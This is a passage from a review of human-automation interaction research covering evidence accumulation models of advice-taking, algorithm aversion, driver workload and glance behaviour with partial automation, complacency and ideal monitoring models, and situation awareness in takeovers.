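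The scheme also changes what counts as good use of the aid. Participants' overall accuracy with the aid was about .92, higher than their own .89 and the aid's .90. For someone with their manual accuracy, the ideal shift in criterion would have been about 0.90, which would have given an accuracy of .95. Their actual shift was roughly 0.3 to 0.6, so if the goal is accuracy, they used the aid too little (disuse). But because errors of acceptance cost nine times as much, the shift that earns the largest bonus is only about 0.24, so if the goal is the bonus, they relied on the aid too much (misuse). At the average accuracies, they would have earned about $3.11 per block with the aid and $3.46 by ignoring it.

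It is therefore unclear why inhibition dominated. People may have adopted it because of the penalty, or because the aid was about as accurate as they were. Or inhibition may be how people generally handle two conflicting sources. Strickland and colleagues compare it with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of ink a word is printed in. The word "red" in green ink slows them much more than the word "green" in green ink speeds them up.

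A later experiment makes it less likely that people use advice in one fixed way. *Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) compared aids that were right 75% and 95% of the time. With the 75% aids, the advice mainly held back the answer it contradicted, as in the earlier study. With the 95% aids, people also accumulated evidence directly from the advice (excitation), so it could help trigger an answer as well as hold one back.

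People who accumulated more evidence directly from the aid also tended to trust it more. Strickland and colleagues suggest that this accumulation is a mechanism by which trust affects decisions. It would fill a gap in earlier theories, which describe trust as influencing reliance but don't explain what happens during a decision. Like other correlations between trust and reliance, however, this one doesn't establish that trust comes first. In the 2021 experiment, trust ratings were not significantly related to how much the aid had changed a person's accuracy or speed, but 24 people are too few to detect a modest correlation.

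*An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that people rely largely on inhibition when the aid is no better than they are, and begin to use excitation when it is better. This behaviour is sensible, and the rule fits both experiments. But an aid's advantage over a person depends on the person's accuracy as well as the aid's reliability. A proper test of the rule would give everyone the same aid and vary the difficulty of the task, so that the aid was better than some people and worse than others. Varying the penalty separately would show how much of the inhibition was due to the payment scheme.

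The 2026 guide also fits a version of the model to an experiment in which some blocks added a second task, watching for particular call signs. Inhibition was clear in those blocks. In the blocks without the second task, which were closest to the 2021 experiment, one statistical test supported inhibition and another was almost exactly neutral. The evidence for excitation was weak in both kinds of block.

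### Greater caution towards an AI

Accumulation models can also explain algorithm aversion in several ways. When advice comes from an algorithm, people may gather evidence more slowly, start out less inclined to agree, or require more evidence before giving any answer. The last of these, response caution, appears in the model as higher thresholds.

van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, compared the three. In each of two online experiments, 46 people looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. The advice was right 60% to 67% of the time. It supposedly came from an AI in one block of trials and from people in the other. Those people were fellow participants in the first experiment and trained radiologists in the second.

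Participants took longer to respond to the AI's advice than to people's, by 90 milliseconds in the first experiment and 47 in the second. In the model, higher thresholds explained the delay, and there was no sign that the AI's advice changed the rate of accumulation or the preference for agreeing. In the first experiment, the estimated distance to the threshold for agreeing with correct advice was 3.90 for the AI and 3.51 for people, with a 99% probability that the AI's was higher.

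The second experiment gave weaker support. The equivalent probability was 82%, and the threshold for disagreeing with correct advice was probably lower for the AI. Van Maanen and colleagues had expected the radiologists to strengthen the aversion, but the difference in response times was about half as large. They acknowledge that the effect is small. The preference for agreeing with advice, whatever its source, was 5 to 30 times larger.

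The thresholds are also hard to interpret as caution. In the best model for each experiment, they depended on whether the advice was correct, which a participant can't know before judging the X-ray. Strickland and colleagues had kept their thresholds the same for conflicts and safe pairs for this reason. When van Maanen and colleagues removed this dependence, the model fit worse. So something other than caution set in advance may have affected their estimates, although the comparison between the AI and people holds in most conditions.

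Even if the account is right, it explains hesitation better than rejection. Raising the thresholds for both answers makes people look longer, which may be wise when the adviser is wrong a third of the time. In the first experiment, participants agreed with the AI as often as with people. In the second, they agreed with the AI less often only on X-rays without a fracture, where they accepted 88% of its correct advice and 92% of the radiologists'. A small rise in thresholds can't explain why some people refuse to use an algorithm at all, or abandon it after one mistake. The participants were also lay people, and radiologists who can read the X-rays well may respond differently to both kinds of adviser.

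### Rival theories or two levels of description

Signal detection models and accumulator models partly describe the same thing. An accumulator model produces hits and false alarms, from which a researcher can calculate d′ and c. If the advice "conflict" inhibits the answer "safe", the person will report more conflicts, and the calculated criterion will be lower. A sluggish criterion shift is therefore compatible with inhibition in the same person, because the shift measures how far the answers moved and inhibition is a process that can move them.

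They become rivals when the shift in criterion is meant to happen before the person looks. In a race model, the natural equivalent is a change of threshold, so that the recommended answer needs less evidence or the other answer needs more. In 2021, Strickland and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the thresholds changed with each piece of advice, and found no support for it. This counts against a shift made in advance, at least in their task.

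In their task, the aid's advice appeared along with the aircraft, while in the mineral task, Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw it before the image and had time to prepare. Advice could change thresholds when it comes early and rates when it comes late. Bartlett and McCarley cite evidence that people depend on an aid to a similar degree in either order, but two mechanisms can produce the same degree of dependence. *Joint Cognitive Models Reveal Sources of Robust Individual Differences in Conflict Processing* describes an accumulator model for tasks like the Stroop task that combines a brief early influence on the threshold with a lasting influence on the rate. A similar model of advice could estimate how much advice affects each.

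Varying the difficulty would help separate inhibition from a higher threshold. Suppose wrong advice delays a correct answer from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds when the aircraft are easy to judge. In the earlier example, inhibition does this by lowering the rate from 1.5 to 1.2. Raising the threshold from 3 to 3.75 would do the same. Now suppose the aircraft are harder to judge, so that the rate without advice is only 0.75 and the correct answer takes 4.0 seconds. The higher threshold delays it to 5.0 seconds, but inhibition delays it to 6.7.

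If random deferral means that people sometimes obey the aid without looking, correct advice should produce some unusually fast answers. The 2021 experiment found that correct advice didn't speed up answers on average, so its participants probably didn't do this often. But people might also defer at random after looking and disagreeing with the aid, which would save no time.

In that case, the strength of the evidence is more informative than the speed of the answer. Suppose the aid wrongly reports a conflict for some safe pairs. People working alone judge clear safe pairs correctly 95% of the time and borderline ones 65% of the time. With a shift of 0.5, they would overrule the aid on 87% of the clear pairs and 45% of the borderline pairs. If they instead deferred at random, at a rate that also led them to overrule the aid on 45% of the borderline pairs, they would overrule it on only 66%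 of the clear ones, because they would defer as often when they were sure as when they were not.

The 2021 experiment could not make this comparison because it left out borderline cases. The separation limit was 5 nautical miles, but the conflicting pairs came within 1.5 miles of each other and the safe pairs stayed at least 8.5 miles apart. An experiment with pairs passing at 4 and 6 miles, timed advice and several levels of reliability could test all of these accounts on the same people.

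It would also have to allow for people who mix strategies, as Tikhomirov and colleagues' participants seem to have done. Before running it, researchers could simulate people who judge for themselves on most trials and follow the machine's advice on the rest, then fit the accumulator model to the simulated answers and response times. If the fit indicated inhibition even though the simulation included none, researchers would need to re-examine the existing evidence for inhibition.

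## Workload, attention and the monitoring of automation

Participants in the air traffic experiments on advice had eight seconds to judge one pair of aircraft, so they had little reason to look elsewhere. People who supervise automation usually have other work as well. They can weigh their own evidence against the machine's only if they take the time to look at their own, and whether they do depends partly on their workload.

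Workload is a demand on limited mental capacity, but researchers may measure any of three quantities under that name. Task demand is the capacity a person would need to do all her tasks properly. Felt effort is how hard she thinks she is working. Spare capacity is what she has left for anything new. Automation can change one of these without changing the others, or raise one while lowering another.

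Suppose a driver has 100 units of capacity. When she drives by hand, steering and speed control take 50 units and watching the traffic takes 20, so demand is 70 and she has 30 to spare. A car that steers and controls its own speed removes the first 50 units, but she now has to check the car. If checking takes 15, demand falls to 35. If the car behaves so unpredictably that checking takes 60, demand rises to 80. Bainbridge had this possibility in mind when she wrote that automation may expand the problems with the human operator instead of eliminating them.

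Suppose a driver has 100 units of attention and her task demands 35, including 15 for checking the automation. If she skips the checking, she uses only 20 units, so she feels little effort and has 80 to spare, although the task still demands 35. A low effort rating on a questionnaire could therefore mean either that the car is easy to supervise or that the driver isn't supervising it.

### Workload and glances in partly automated cars

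*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. The studies compared manual driving with partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver has to keep watching. Some measured workload with questionnaires, usually the NASA Task Load Index, and others with physiological signs such as heart rate and pupil size. The behavioural measures came mostly from the detection response task, in which drivers respond to a light, sound or vibration every three to five seconds. Slow responses supposedly mean that driving leaves little spare capacity.

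| Measure | Average difference, in standard deviations | Workload was higher |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.23 (not significant) | When driving by hand |
| Physiological signs | 0.03 (not significant) | With automation |
| Behavioural measures | 0.13 | With automation |
| All measures | 0.04 (not significant) | When driving by hand |

In the 2014 meta-analysis, workload tended to fall as the degree of automation rose, but Vasta and Biondi conclude that manual and partly automated driving probably impose similar workloads. An average effect near zero is hard to interpret when it combines measures of different quantities. In one study they include, by Stapel and colleagues, 16 drivers reported less workload with the automation on but responded more slowly in the detection task. Their heart rates didn't differ. If the questionnaire measured felt effort and the detection task measured spare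 capacity, both effects could be real, and averaging would hide them.

Vasta and Biondi raise another explanation for the slow responses. Drivers with too little to do may stop paying attention to everything, including the light they are supposed to respond to. The same reaction time can therefore result from too much workload or too little, so Vasta and Biondi advise researchers to check behavioural measures against questionnaires or physiology.

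The questionnaire results varied more between studies than chance would explain. Drivers rated driving by hand 0.58 standard deviations harder than using automation in studies that gave them a second task in both modes, but only 0.06 harder in the others. Automation may save capacity that drivers notice only when they have another use for it. Vasta and Biondi also found signs of publication bias in the workload results, so the small differences in the table could be exaggerated.

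The evidence about where drivers look is much clearer. They looked away from the road and other relevant areas more often with automation on, by about half a standard deviation, and there was no sign of publication bias. They also did more things unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, but this difference came mainly from three simulator samples. On real roads it was small and not significant.

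One explanation is that drivers regulate their own workload. They hang up the phone before a difficult manoeuvre and pick it up at a red light. When automation makes driving easier, they find something else to do. This could keep their total workload about the same while they look away from the road.

Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, propose instead that attentional capacity shrinks when workload falls. In the earlier example, automation lowers demand from 70 units to 35. If the driver's capacity stays at 100, she has 65 units to spare. If it shrinks to 60, she has only 25, fewer than the 30 she had when driving by hand. She could handle an emergency that suddenly raised demand to 80 if her capacity were still 100, but not if it had shrunk to 60, unless it recovered very quickly. Shrinking capacity would explain how drivers can report less effort and also respond more slowly.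 The explanation is risky, though, because researchers can't observe capacity directly and could explain almost any result by assuming it changed.

### Missing failures when there is other work to do

People who look away from an automated system sometimes miss its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how often this happens in two experiments using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 participants steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, and participants were supposed to catch the ones it missed.

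The automation's reliability stayed low or high throughout for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those with variable reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

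The single-task result suggests that the misses were not caused by an inability to see the malfunctions or by not knowing what to do about them. Boredom alone doesn't explain them either, since watching one automated system with nothing else to do is presumably at least as boring as watching it while flying. The result is also hard to reconcile with Young and Stanton's idea that low workload shrinks capacity. If it does, the people with only one task should have had the least capacity, yet they did very well. Perhaps even a reduced capacity is enough for such an easy task.

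*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributes complacency mainly to manual tasks competing with the automated task for the operator's attention. The review also discusses automation bias, which covers two kinds of error in using imperfect decision aids. An operator makes an omission error when she fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and a commission error when she follows the aid's wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, overlap because in both cases the operator pays too little attention to information that would reveal the machine's mistake.

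They report that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias. The finding about experts partly answers Jamieson and Skraaning's complaint that the field relies too heavily on students. The integrated model is a framework in which personal, situational and automation-related characteristics interact. A designer can use it as a list of things to consider, but it doesn't predict how many failures an operator will miss.

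### How often an ideal monitor would look

Neville Moray objected to the word "complacency". Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000) as writing that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals". An operator with several tasks can't watch all of them continuously, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures. On this view, a missed failure is evidence of complacency only if the operator looked less often than an ideal monitor would have.

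A small example shows what this standard requires. An operator glances at an automated system every τ seconds. Each glance costs k seconds of manual work. The automation fails λ times per second on average, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed does as much harm as losing c seconds of manual work. A failure waits τ/2 seconds on average for the next glance, so the total cost per second is

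k/τ + λcτ/2

The first term falls as glances become rarer, and the second rises. The cost is lowest when

τ = √(2k / λc)

If k is 1 and c is 3, the best interval is 20 seconds when the automation fails once every ten minutes and 40 seconds when it fails once every 40 minutes. With no manual work to lose, k is zero and the operator should look all the time. An ideal monitor would therefore also detect failures very efficiently when monitoring is the only task, so finding that people do this is not by itself evidence that they monitor badly when they have several tasks.

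Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the operator notices it within ten seconds. Fay, whose automation is less reliable, checks it every 25 seconds, while Gus, whose automation is more reliable, checks it every 40 seconds.

| | Interval between looks | Best interval | Failures detected within ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 25 s | 20 s | 40% |
| Gus | 40 s | 40 s | 25% |

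Gus monitors optimally and Fay monitors too little, even though Gus misses more failures. Comparing only their detection rates would therefore wrongly identify Gus as the one at fault. Fay's error is small, raising her total cost to only 2.5% above the minimum.

The answer depends on how much harm a missed failure does. Suppose a failure does no harm if the operator catches it within ten seconds, but is as bad as 300 seconds of manual work if she doesn't. For intervals longer than ten seconds, each glance has an expected benefit of 5 seconds with Fay's automation and 1.25 with Gus's, which in both cases exceeds the 1 second lost to the glance. Both should therefore look every ten seconds, since looking more often would not help. By this standard, Gus is the worse monitor.

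*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, applied this kind of reasoning to a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. In their model, too, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They then used the model to evaluate the efficiency of monitoring in previously published data. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, but became more efficient over time.

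Bagheri and Jamieson consider this improvement inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse as people grow used to reliable automation. The improvement suggests that participants were still learning how to divide their attention. But the same participants monitored less efficiently than the others, which fits the usual account. A person can monitor inefficiently even when looking often enough, though, by looking at the wrong moments.

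An ideal monitor also knows the costs and the failure rate, which real operators must learn or guess. Jokinen et al. (2021), in *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation*, built some of this uncertainty into an earlier version of their driving model, which includes the driver's beliefs about risk. Drivers in a simulator adapted their glances and lane-keeping much as the model did. A person can therefore allocate attention sensibly given her beliefs and still look too rarely because those beliefs are wrong.

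### Learning not to respond

Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky thought researchers knew well when complacency occurs and how to prevent it, but lacked a strong psychological theory of it. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000), they proposed a model made of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. Activity in one unit spreads to others in proportion to those strengths, which change with experience. Such a model does not have to calculate how often looking would be worthwhile.

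Their model reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the recovery when operators intermittently get control back. A much simpler network, with a single adjustable connection, shows how learning can produce most of this pattern.

1. A malfunction on the display activates a unit, which passes its activity to a response unit through a connection of strength w.
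2. Other tasks activate competing responses with a combined strength of m. The chance that the operator responds to the malfunction is w / (w + m).
3. After each malfunction, the connection changes by 0.1 × (t − w). Here t is 1 if the malfunction needed the operator's response and 0 if the automation dealt with it.

Suppose w starts at 1, because the operator has been doing the job by hand, and the automation then handles nine malfunctions out of ten. If she eventually learns of every failure, the average strength of the connection changes as follows.

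| | w | Chance of responding, no other tasks (m = 0) | Some other tasks (m = 0.5) | Many other tasks (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1.00 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| After 20 malfunctions with automation | 0.21 | 100% | 30% | 17% |
| After 10 more handled by hand | 0.72 | 100% | 59% | 42% |
| After 10 more with automation | 0.32 | 100% | 39% | 24% |

The operator becomes less likely to respond because the automation usually makes her response unnecessary. With no competing tasks, her weakened tendency to respond is still enough for her to catch failures, as in the 1993 experiments. The decline is more serious when she has more tasks, and a period of manual work partly reverses it. If she never found out about the failures she missed, her tendency to respond would weaken further.

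*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* describes an experiment on such a period of manual work. Participants steered and managed fuel over three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. In one group, everyone took over engine monitoring for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation. The simple network predicts better detection after the manual period, followed by another decline.

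The simple network can't explain the large benefit of variable reliability. Suppose one group's automation always misses 10% of malfunctions, another's always misses 40%, and a third group's alternates between the two. With m at 0.5, the chances of responding in the first two groups settle at 17% and 44%, an average of 31%. The third group's average is at most 33%, hardly higher, but Parasuraman and colleagues found a substantial difference.

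A model therefore needs a component that responds to changes in reliability. One candidate is the two-speed learner that fitted students' estimates of reliability. Its slow and fast estimates diverge when reliability changes, and a large gap between them could draw attention back to the display. Switching reliability every ten minutes would keep reopening the gap. Reproducing the variable-reliability effect is thus an achievement for Farrell and Lewandowsky's model, but all four findings were already known, and new predictions would have been a harder test.

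### Software that predicts what operators miss

Designers need a model that they can apply to a display before anyone builds it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, describes one, called SEEV after its four terms:

Tendency to look at an area = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly an area attracts the eye, and effort is how far the eye has to travel to reach it. Expectancy is how often something happens there, and value is how much it matters to the task. An ideal monitor would consider only expectancy, value and the time it takes to move the eyes. People also respond to salience, so a flashing but unimportant light can draw them away from a dull gauge that matters more.

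An extended version predicts whether a person will notice an unexpected change. Wickens and several collaborators built it into three software tools for NASA. The first evaluates flight management systems, the computers that help pilots plan and fly a route. It penalises designs in which important changes are faint, unexpected, far from where the pilot is looking, or likely to occur when the pilot is busy. Five people used it to rate three designs, and their ratings ranked the designs in the order the developers expected. This is a weak test, because chance alone would produce that order one time in six and the comparison used no data on pilots' behaviour.

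The second tool predicts how well people supervise a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. In the experiment used to check it, 36 trained participants each moved the arm by hand, followed a line marking the recommended path, or let an autopilot follow the line. The automation worked perfectly until the last of seven trials, when it received the wrong coordinates and the path led into a table. The warning of nearby hazards also failed. Participants with more automation did better at routine work but responded worse to this failure.

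In the model, the response is poor because operators look at the display less. An autopilot moves the arm smoothly, so there is less to see, and operators don't expect it to fail. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.97, but there were only three conditions. If the correlation comes from three averages, chance alone would produce one at least that strong, in either direction, about one time in six.

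The third tool covers people with several tasks. Its predictions depend on the degree and reliability of the automation, how noticeable the failure is, and whether a failed aid gives wrong advice or none. In the test, participants worked with the robotic arm while monitoring a system that controlled the air in a spacecraft cabin. An aid normally helped them diagnose and repair faults, but at the end of the experiment it unexpectedly gave no advice. The tool predicted how long people took to detect and repair faults with and without the aid, at two levels of workload. Predicted and actual times correlated at 0.99 for detection and 0.88 for repair.

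These are better tests than the comparison of flight systems, because the developers compared the predictions with people's behaviour. But four averages are still very few, and a correlation doesn't show that the predicted times were right. A tool that predicted twice the actual time in every condition would have a correlation of 1. The tools are therefore more credible for ranking designs than for forecasting how many seconds an operator will take.

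"Complacency" is a somewhat misleading name for what the second tool predicts. Much of the predicted decline in looking comes from low expectancy, and an ideal monitor may also look less at something that rarely fails. Even if the tool correctly predicts where people look, that doesn't show they should have looked more.

### When help with one task slows another

If automation frees capacity, people should do better on their other tasks. A study presented in 2025 used an accumulation model to test this with two tasks, only one of which had an automated aid. The unaided task tested prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when a particular cue appears. An air traffic controller, for example, may have to remember to treat one flight differently when it enters her airspace.

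Providing the aid slowed the accumulation of evidence for the unaided task. A simple account of freed capacity predicts the opposite. But the aid only gave advice, so people still had to make every decision and also consider the advice. A machine that took over the first task completely might have had a different effect.

When people had only the aided task, the advice made evidence accumulate faster for the recommended answer and more slowly for the other one. When they also had an unaided task, they adjusted the balance between these effects in a way that helped them complete it.

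A race between responses suggests why it matters whether advice speeds up the recommended response or only slows the alternative. Suppose a controller sees a flight that needs a special response instead of the routine one, and each response requires 3 units of evidence. Without an aid, evidence accumulates at 2 units per second for the special response and 1.5 for the routine one, so the special response wins in 1.5 seconds against 2. Now an aid recommends the routine response, which slows the special response to 1.7 units per second, so it takes 1.76 seconds. If the advice also speeds up the routine response to 1.8 units per second, that response takes only 1.67 seconds, and the controller forgets the special one. If the advice only slows the special response, the routine one still takes 2 seconds and the special response wins.

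Inhibition would therefore protect the second task. This fits the earlier finding that inhibition was clearest when people also had to watch for call signs. In the 2025 model, thresholds for both tasks were also lower when people had advice, which means they answered on less evidence. Its developers interpret this as greater reliance on the automation. A workload measure would not have separated the slower accumulation from the lower thresholds. The two might need different remedies, such as a clearer cue for the slower accumulation and an instruction to take more time for the lower thresholds.

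### Predictions that could separate the accounts

All these accounts can predict that people miss more failures when they have competing tasks. The ideal monitor, the learning network and SEEV can also predict that people check automation less when it rarely fails. Another experiment showing that busy people overlook the failures of reliable automation would therefore do little to distinguish between them.

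Changing how harmful a missed failure is would better distinguish an ideal monitor from the simple learning network. In the example where harm builds up over time, an ideal monitor who is told that the harm has quadrupled will immediately look twice as often. The simple learning network won't change until the operator has had to respond more often. If people adjusted at once, that would also show that instructions can affect monitoring, even though Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that instructions don't prevent automation bias.

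Returning control to participants for ten minutes can distinguish the ideal-monitor account from the learning-network account if participants already know the automation's failure rate. The manual period then gives an ideal monitor no new information, so she should go back to her old monitoring schedule. Under the learning-network account, performance should improve temporarily. If participants don't know the failure rate, they may learn something about it while working by hand, so a change could be consistent with both accounts.

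Making the manual task easier would test Young and Stanton's proposal that attentional capacity shrinks with demand. An ideal monitor should look at the automation at least as often as before, because looking away from the manual task would do less harm. If the proposal is right, any extra looking may not help the monitor detect more failures. Drivers who regulate their own workload might find something else to do instead of looking more often, so the experimenter would have to control what other activities were available.

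These experiments should record both where people look and what they notice. A sampling model that treats every look as a successful check will fail if people look at a wrong value without noticing it. The attentional account allows for this, because a person can look at a gauge while thinking about something else.

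## Situation awareness as an explanation of failed takeovers

Researchers often explain a poor takeover from automation by saying that the operator did not know what was going on when she took over. Mica Endsley, the engineer who formally defined situation awareness in 1988, divides it into three levels. Suppose a relief valve in a power plant has stuck open. At the first level, perception, the operator knows the valve is open. At the second, comprehension, she knows the plant is losing coolant through it. At the third, projection, she knows the pressure will fall too low in about four minutes unless she isolates the valve.

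Awareness is different from the attention, memory and general knowledge that produce it. The operator reads the valve's indicator by attending to it, and she remembers the reading after she looks elsewhere. Her general knowledge of the system, learned in training, includes what the valve does and why a stuck one is dangerous. As with the importance ratings in the nuclear simulator, she can know that the valve matters without knowing whether it is open.

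Awareness can also rise or fall as workload increases. Checking the panel more often takes effort and improves awareness, while effort spent on another task reduces it.

### Asking people what they know

The best-known measure is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the displays and asks questions about all three levels of situation awareness. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record, so the score doesn't depend on how well the participant was performing or how confident she felt.

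Blanking the screen before asking questions makes the score depend on memory. An air traffic controller who can find any aircraft's altitude in half a second may not bother to remember it, and will score badly. The Situation Present Assessment Method avoids this by leaving the displays on and timing the answers. It gives credit for knowing where to look, but a quick answer may come from a glance made after the question rather than from what the controller already knew.

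Ratings are easier to collect, but they measure something else. In the ten-question version of the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people score each question from 1 to 7. Three questions concern the demands of the situation, four concern the attention the person can supply, and three concern understanding. The total is

Awareness rating = understanding − (demand − supply)

If the job gets harder and an operator raises each of her three demand ratings by two points, her awareness rating drops by six points, on a scale from −14 to 46, even if she knows as much as before. People also can't report what they don't know they have missed, which may be why the drivers in the Macquarie study overestimated their awareness.

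A third approach infers awareness from performance. The Global Implicit Measure, designed to guide automatic help for pilots, compares what a pilot achieves from moment to moment with what the mission requires. A shortfall may mean that the pilot is unaware of something, or is aware of it but can't do anything about it.

Using such a measure to explain recovery from a failure is circular, a problem that critics had already raised about the field's constructs. If a researcher scores operators' awareness by how quickly they isolate a valve that has stuck open, the awareness score and the recovery time are the same measurement. The two would correlate perfectly even if every operator knew the valve was open and some were slow only because they fumbled with the controls.

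### The out-of-the-loop problem

People monitoring automation are often slow to notice that it has failed and slow to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that gradually lost power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't notice until it could no longer do so, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before it recovered. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, divide the problem into detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. The 747's autopilot made detection harder by hiding the symptom.

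Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested the role of awareness directly. Participants made route decisions in a car-navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The five levels of control ranged from participants deciding alone to the expert system deciding alone. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

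After the automation failed, participants who had worked with full automation took longer to decide, and partial automation caused less of a delay. Situation awareness was also lower with automation, but only at the level of comprehension. Participants who had used automation perceived the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but understood less of what the facts meant for their choice of route.

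Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing of information was the most likely cause of the loss of awareness, after also considering lost skills, poor vigilance, complacency, and changes in feedback. For example, someone choosing a route has to compare the options, while someone watching a program choose can read the same figures without comparing them.

This explanation holds that automation makes people process information passively, which lowers their situation awareness, and that low awareness slows their recovery when they have to take over. The experiment supports some of these steps more strongly than others.

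| Link | Support in the 1995 experiment |
|---|---|
| Automation makes processing more passive | Inferred from the pattern of results |
| Passive processing lowers awareness | Inferred from the same pattern |
| Automation lowers awareness | Measured by comparing levels of control |
| Low awareness slows recovery | The two went together across levels of control |

The inference about passive processing is reasonable, because participants who had stopped watching should have missed basic facts as well. But it relies on ruling out another explanation, and nobody measured how actively the participants were thinking.

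The last link has a different weakness, which is that people who had been choosing routes by hand had also been practising the task that everyone faced after the failure. Unless all the participants had trained until more practice made no difference, practice could explain the faster decisions even if awareness had no effect. Later experiments by Sethumadhavan (2009) and by Clark and colleagues (2017) found that awareness correlated with how long people took to resume manual control, but a correlation doesn't rule out this explanation.

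An experimenter could test whether lost awareness slows recovery by changing participants' awareness while keeping the automation the same. Just before the automation fails, half the participants would hear a ten-second summary of the situation, and the other half would hear ten seconds of irrelevant information, so that both groups were equally alert. If the summary didn't speed up recovery, lost awareness would be a poor explanation for the delay.

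Published correlations may also exaggerate the link between awareness and performance in general. Bakdash and colleagues object that Endsley's meta-analysis selected correlations that were statistically significant. In a study of 30 people, for example, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, so even if the true correlation were 0.2, the average of the significant positive results from such studies would be above 0.36.

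### Good awareness and poor recovery

Kaber and Endsley describe an experiment in which awareness and recovery did not vary together. It used the ten-level scheme from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which divides a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

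Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation handed over full manual control three times, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked questions.

Only comprehension differed significantly between levels. It was better at the four levels where the computer selected the option or shared in selecting it, including full automation, than at the other automated levels or under manual control. This reverses the 1995 result. Kaber and Endsley attribute the better comprehension to a lighter task load, which left the students more time to take in the situation.

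Recovery was worst at two levels, batch processing and automated decision making, where targets were queued in advance. Automated decision making was also one of the four levels at which the students understood the task better than they did by hand, but they were slow to regain control and handled fewer targets once they had it. Kaber and Endsley suggest that queuing led the students to think about future targets and ignore what the computer was doing now.

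Supporters of the awareness account can reply that the questions covered task priorities and how much of each task was complete, whereas recovering from a failure requires knowing that the computer has stopped. This is fair, and it means that "awareness" has to be awareness of something in particular. But a researcher who chooses the relevant item only after seeing the results can explain away any mismatch. The experiment also measured awareness and recovery in separate trials, so it can't show whether the students who recovered slowly were unaware at that moment.

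### What drivers do with freed attention

The conflict between the two experiments is less puzzling if automation has two opposite effects on awareness. It frees attention that a person can use to study the situation, but it also removes the need to study it. Which effect is stronger depends on what else there is to do.

In a driving simulator experiment by Ma and Kaber (2005), adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, improved drivers' awareness, while talking on a mobile phone reduced it. Similarly, a 2014 review by Joost de Winter and colleagues found across many studies that drivers with automation were more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they were motivated or instructed to look for things, but less aware if they did something unrelated to driving.

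Drivers are more tempted to do other things when more of the driving is automated. In the studies de Winter and colleagues reviewed, drivers completed about 12% more tasks on an in-car display when using adaptive cruise control than when driving manually, and about 160% more than when driving manually if the car also steered.

Drivers' awareness therefore depends on more than the degree of automation, even for the same car on the same road. Automation may improve awareness in an experiment that forbids phones and reduce it in one that gives drivers a quiz. Neither result shows what drivers will do on their own, because that depends on where they choose to direct their attention.

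### Models that produce awareness

A model of awareness needs rules for where people look, what they take in and how long it stays correct. A simple invented one can show what such rules add. Suppose the relief valve opens or closes at random, λ times a minute on average, and an operator remembers a reading for m minutes on average. If a freeze comes t minutes after the last look that registered, and she guesses when she has forgotten, then

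Chance of a correct answer = ½ + ½ × e^(−(2λ + 1/m) × t)

The term 2λ represents the valve changing after she looked, and 1/m represents forgetting. The values in the table are for a valve that changes once every ten minutes, memories that last five minutes on average, and freezes that come at random moments.

| Operator | Looks at the valve | Looks that register | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
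| Works by hand | Every 2 minutes | All | 84% |
| Watches automation with nothing else to do | Every 30 seconds | Half | 88% |
| Watches automation while doing another task | Every 5 minutes | Half | 62% |

The second operator is passive, so she takes in less from each look than the first, but she looks often enough to make up for it. The third is passive and also looks away. The same automation therefore raises the second operator's awareness and lowers the third's.

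The model also shows why answers to freeze questions can't identify passive processing. An operator who looks every minute and takes in half of what she sees will be right 81% of the time, and so will one who takes in everything but looks only every 2.6 minutes. An eye tracker would distinguish them. A reminder to look would help the second operator, while the first might benefit more from having to make some of the decisions.

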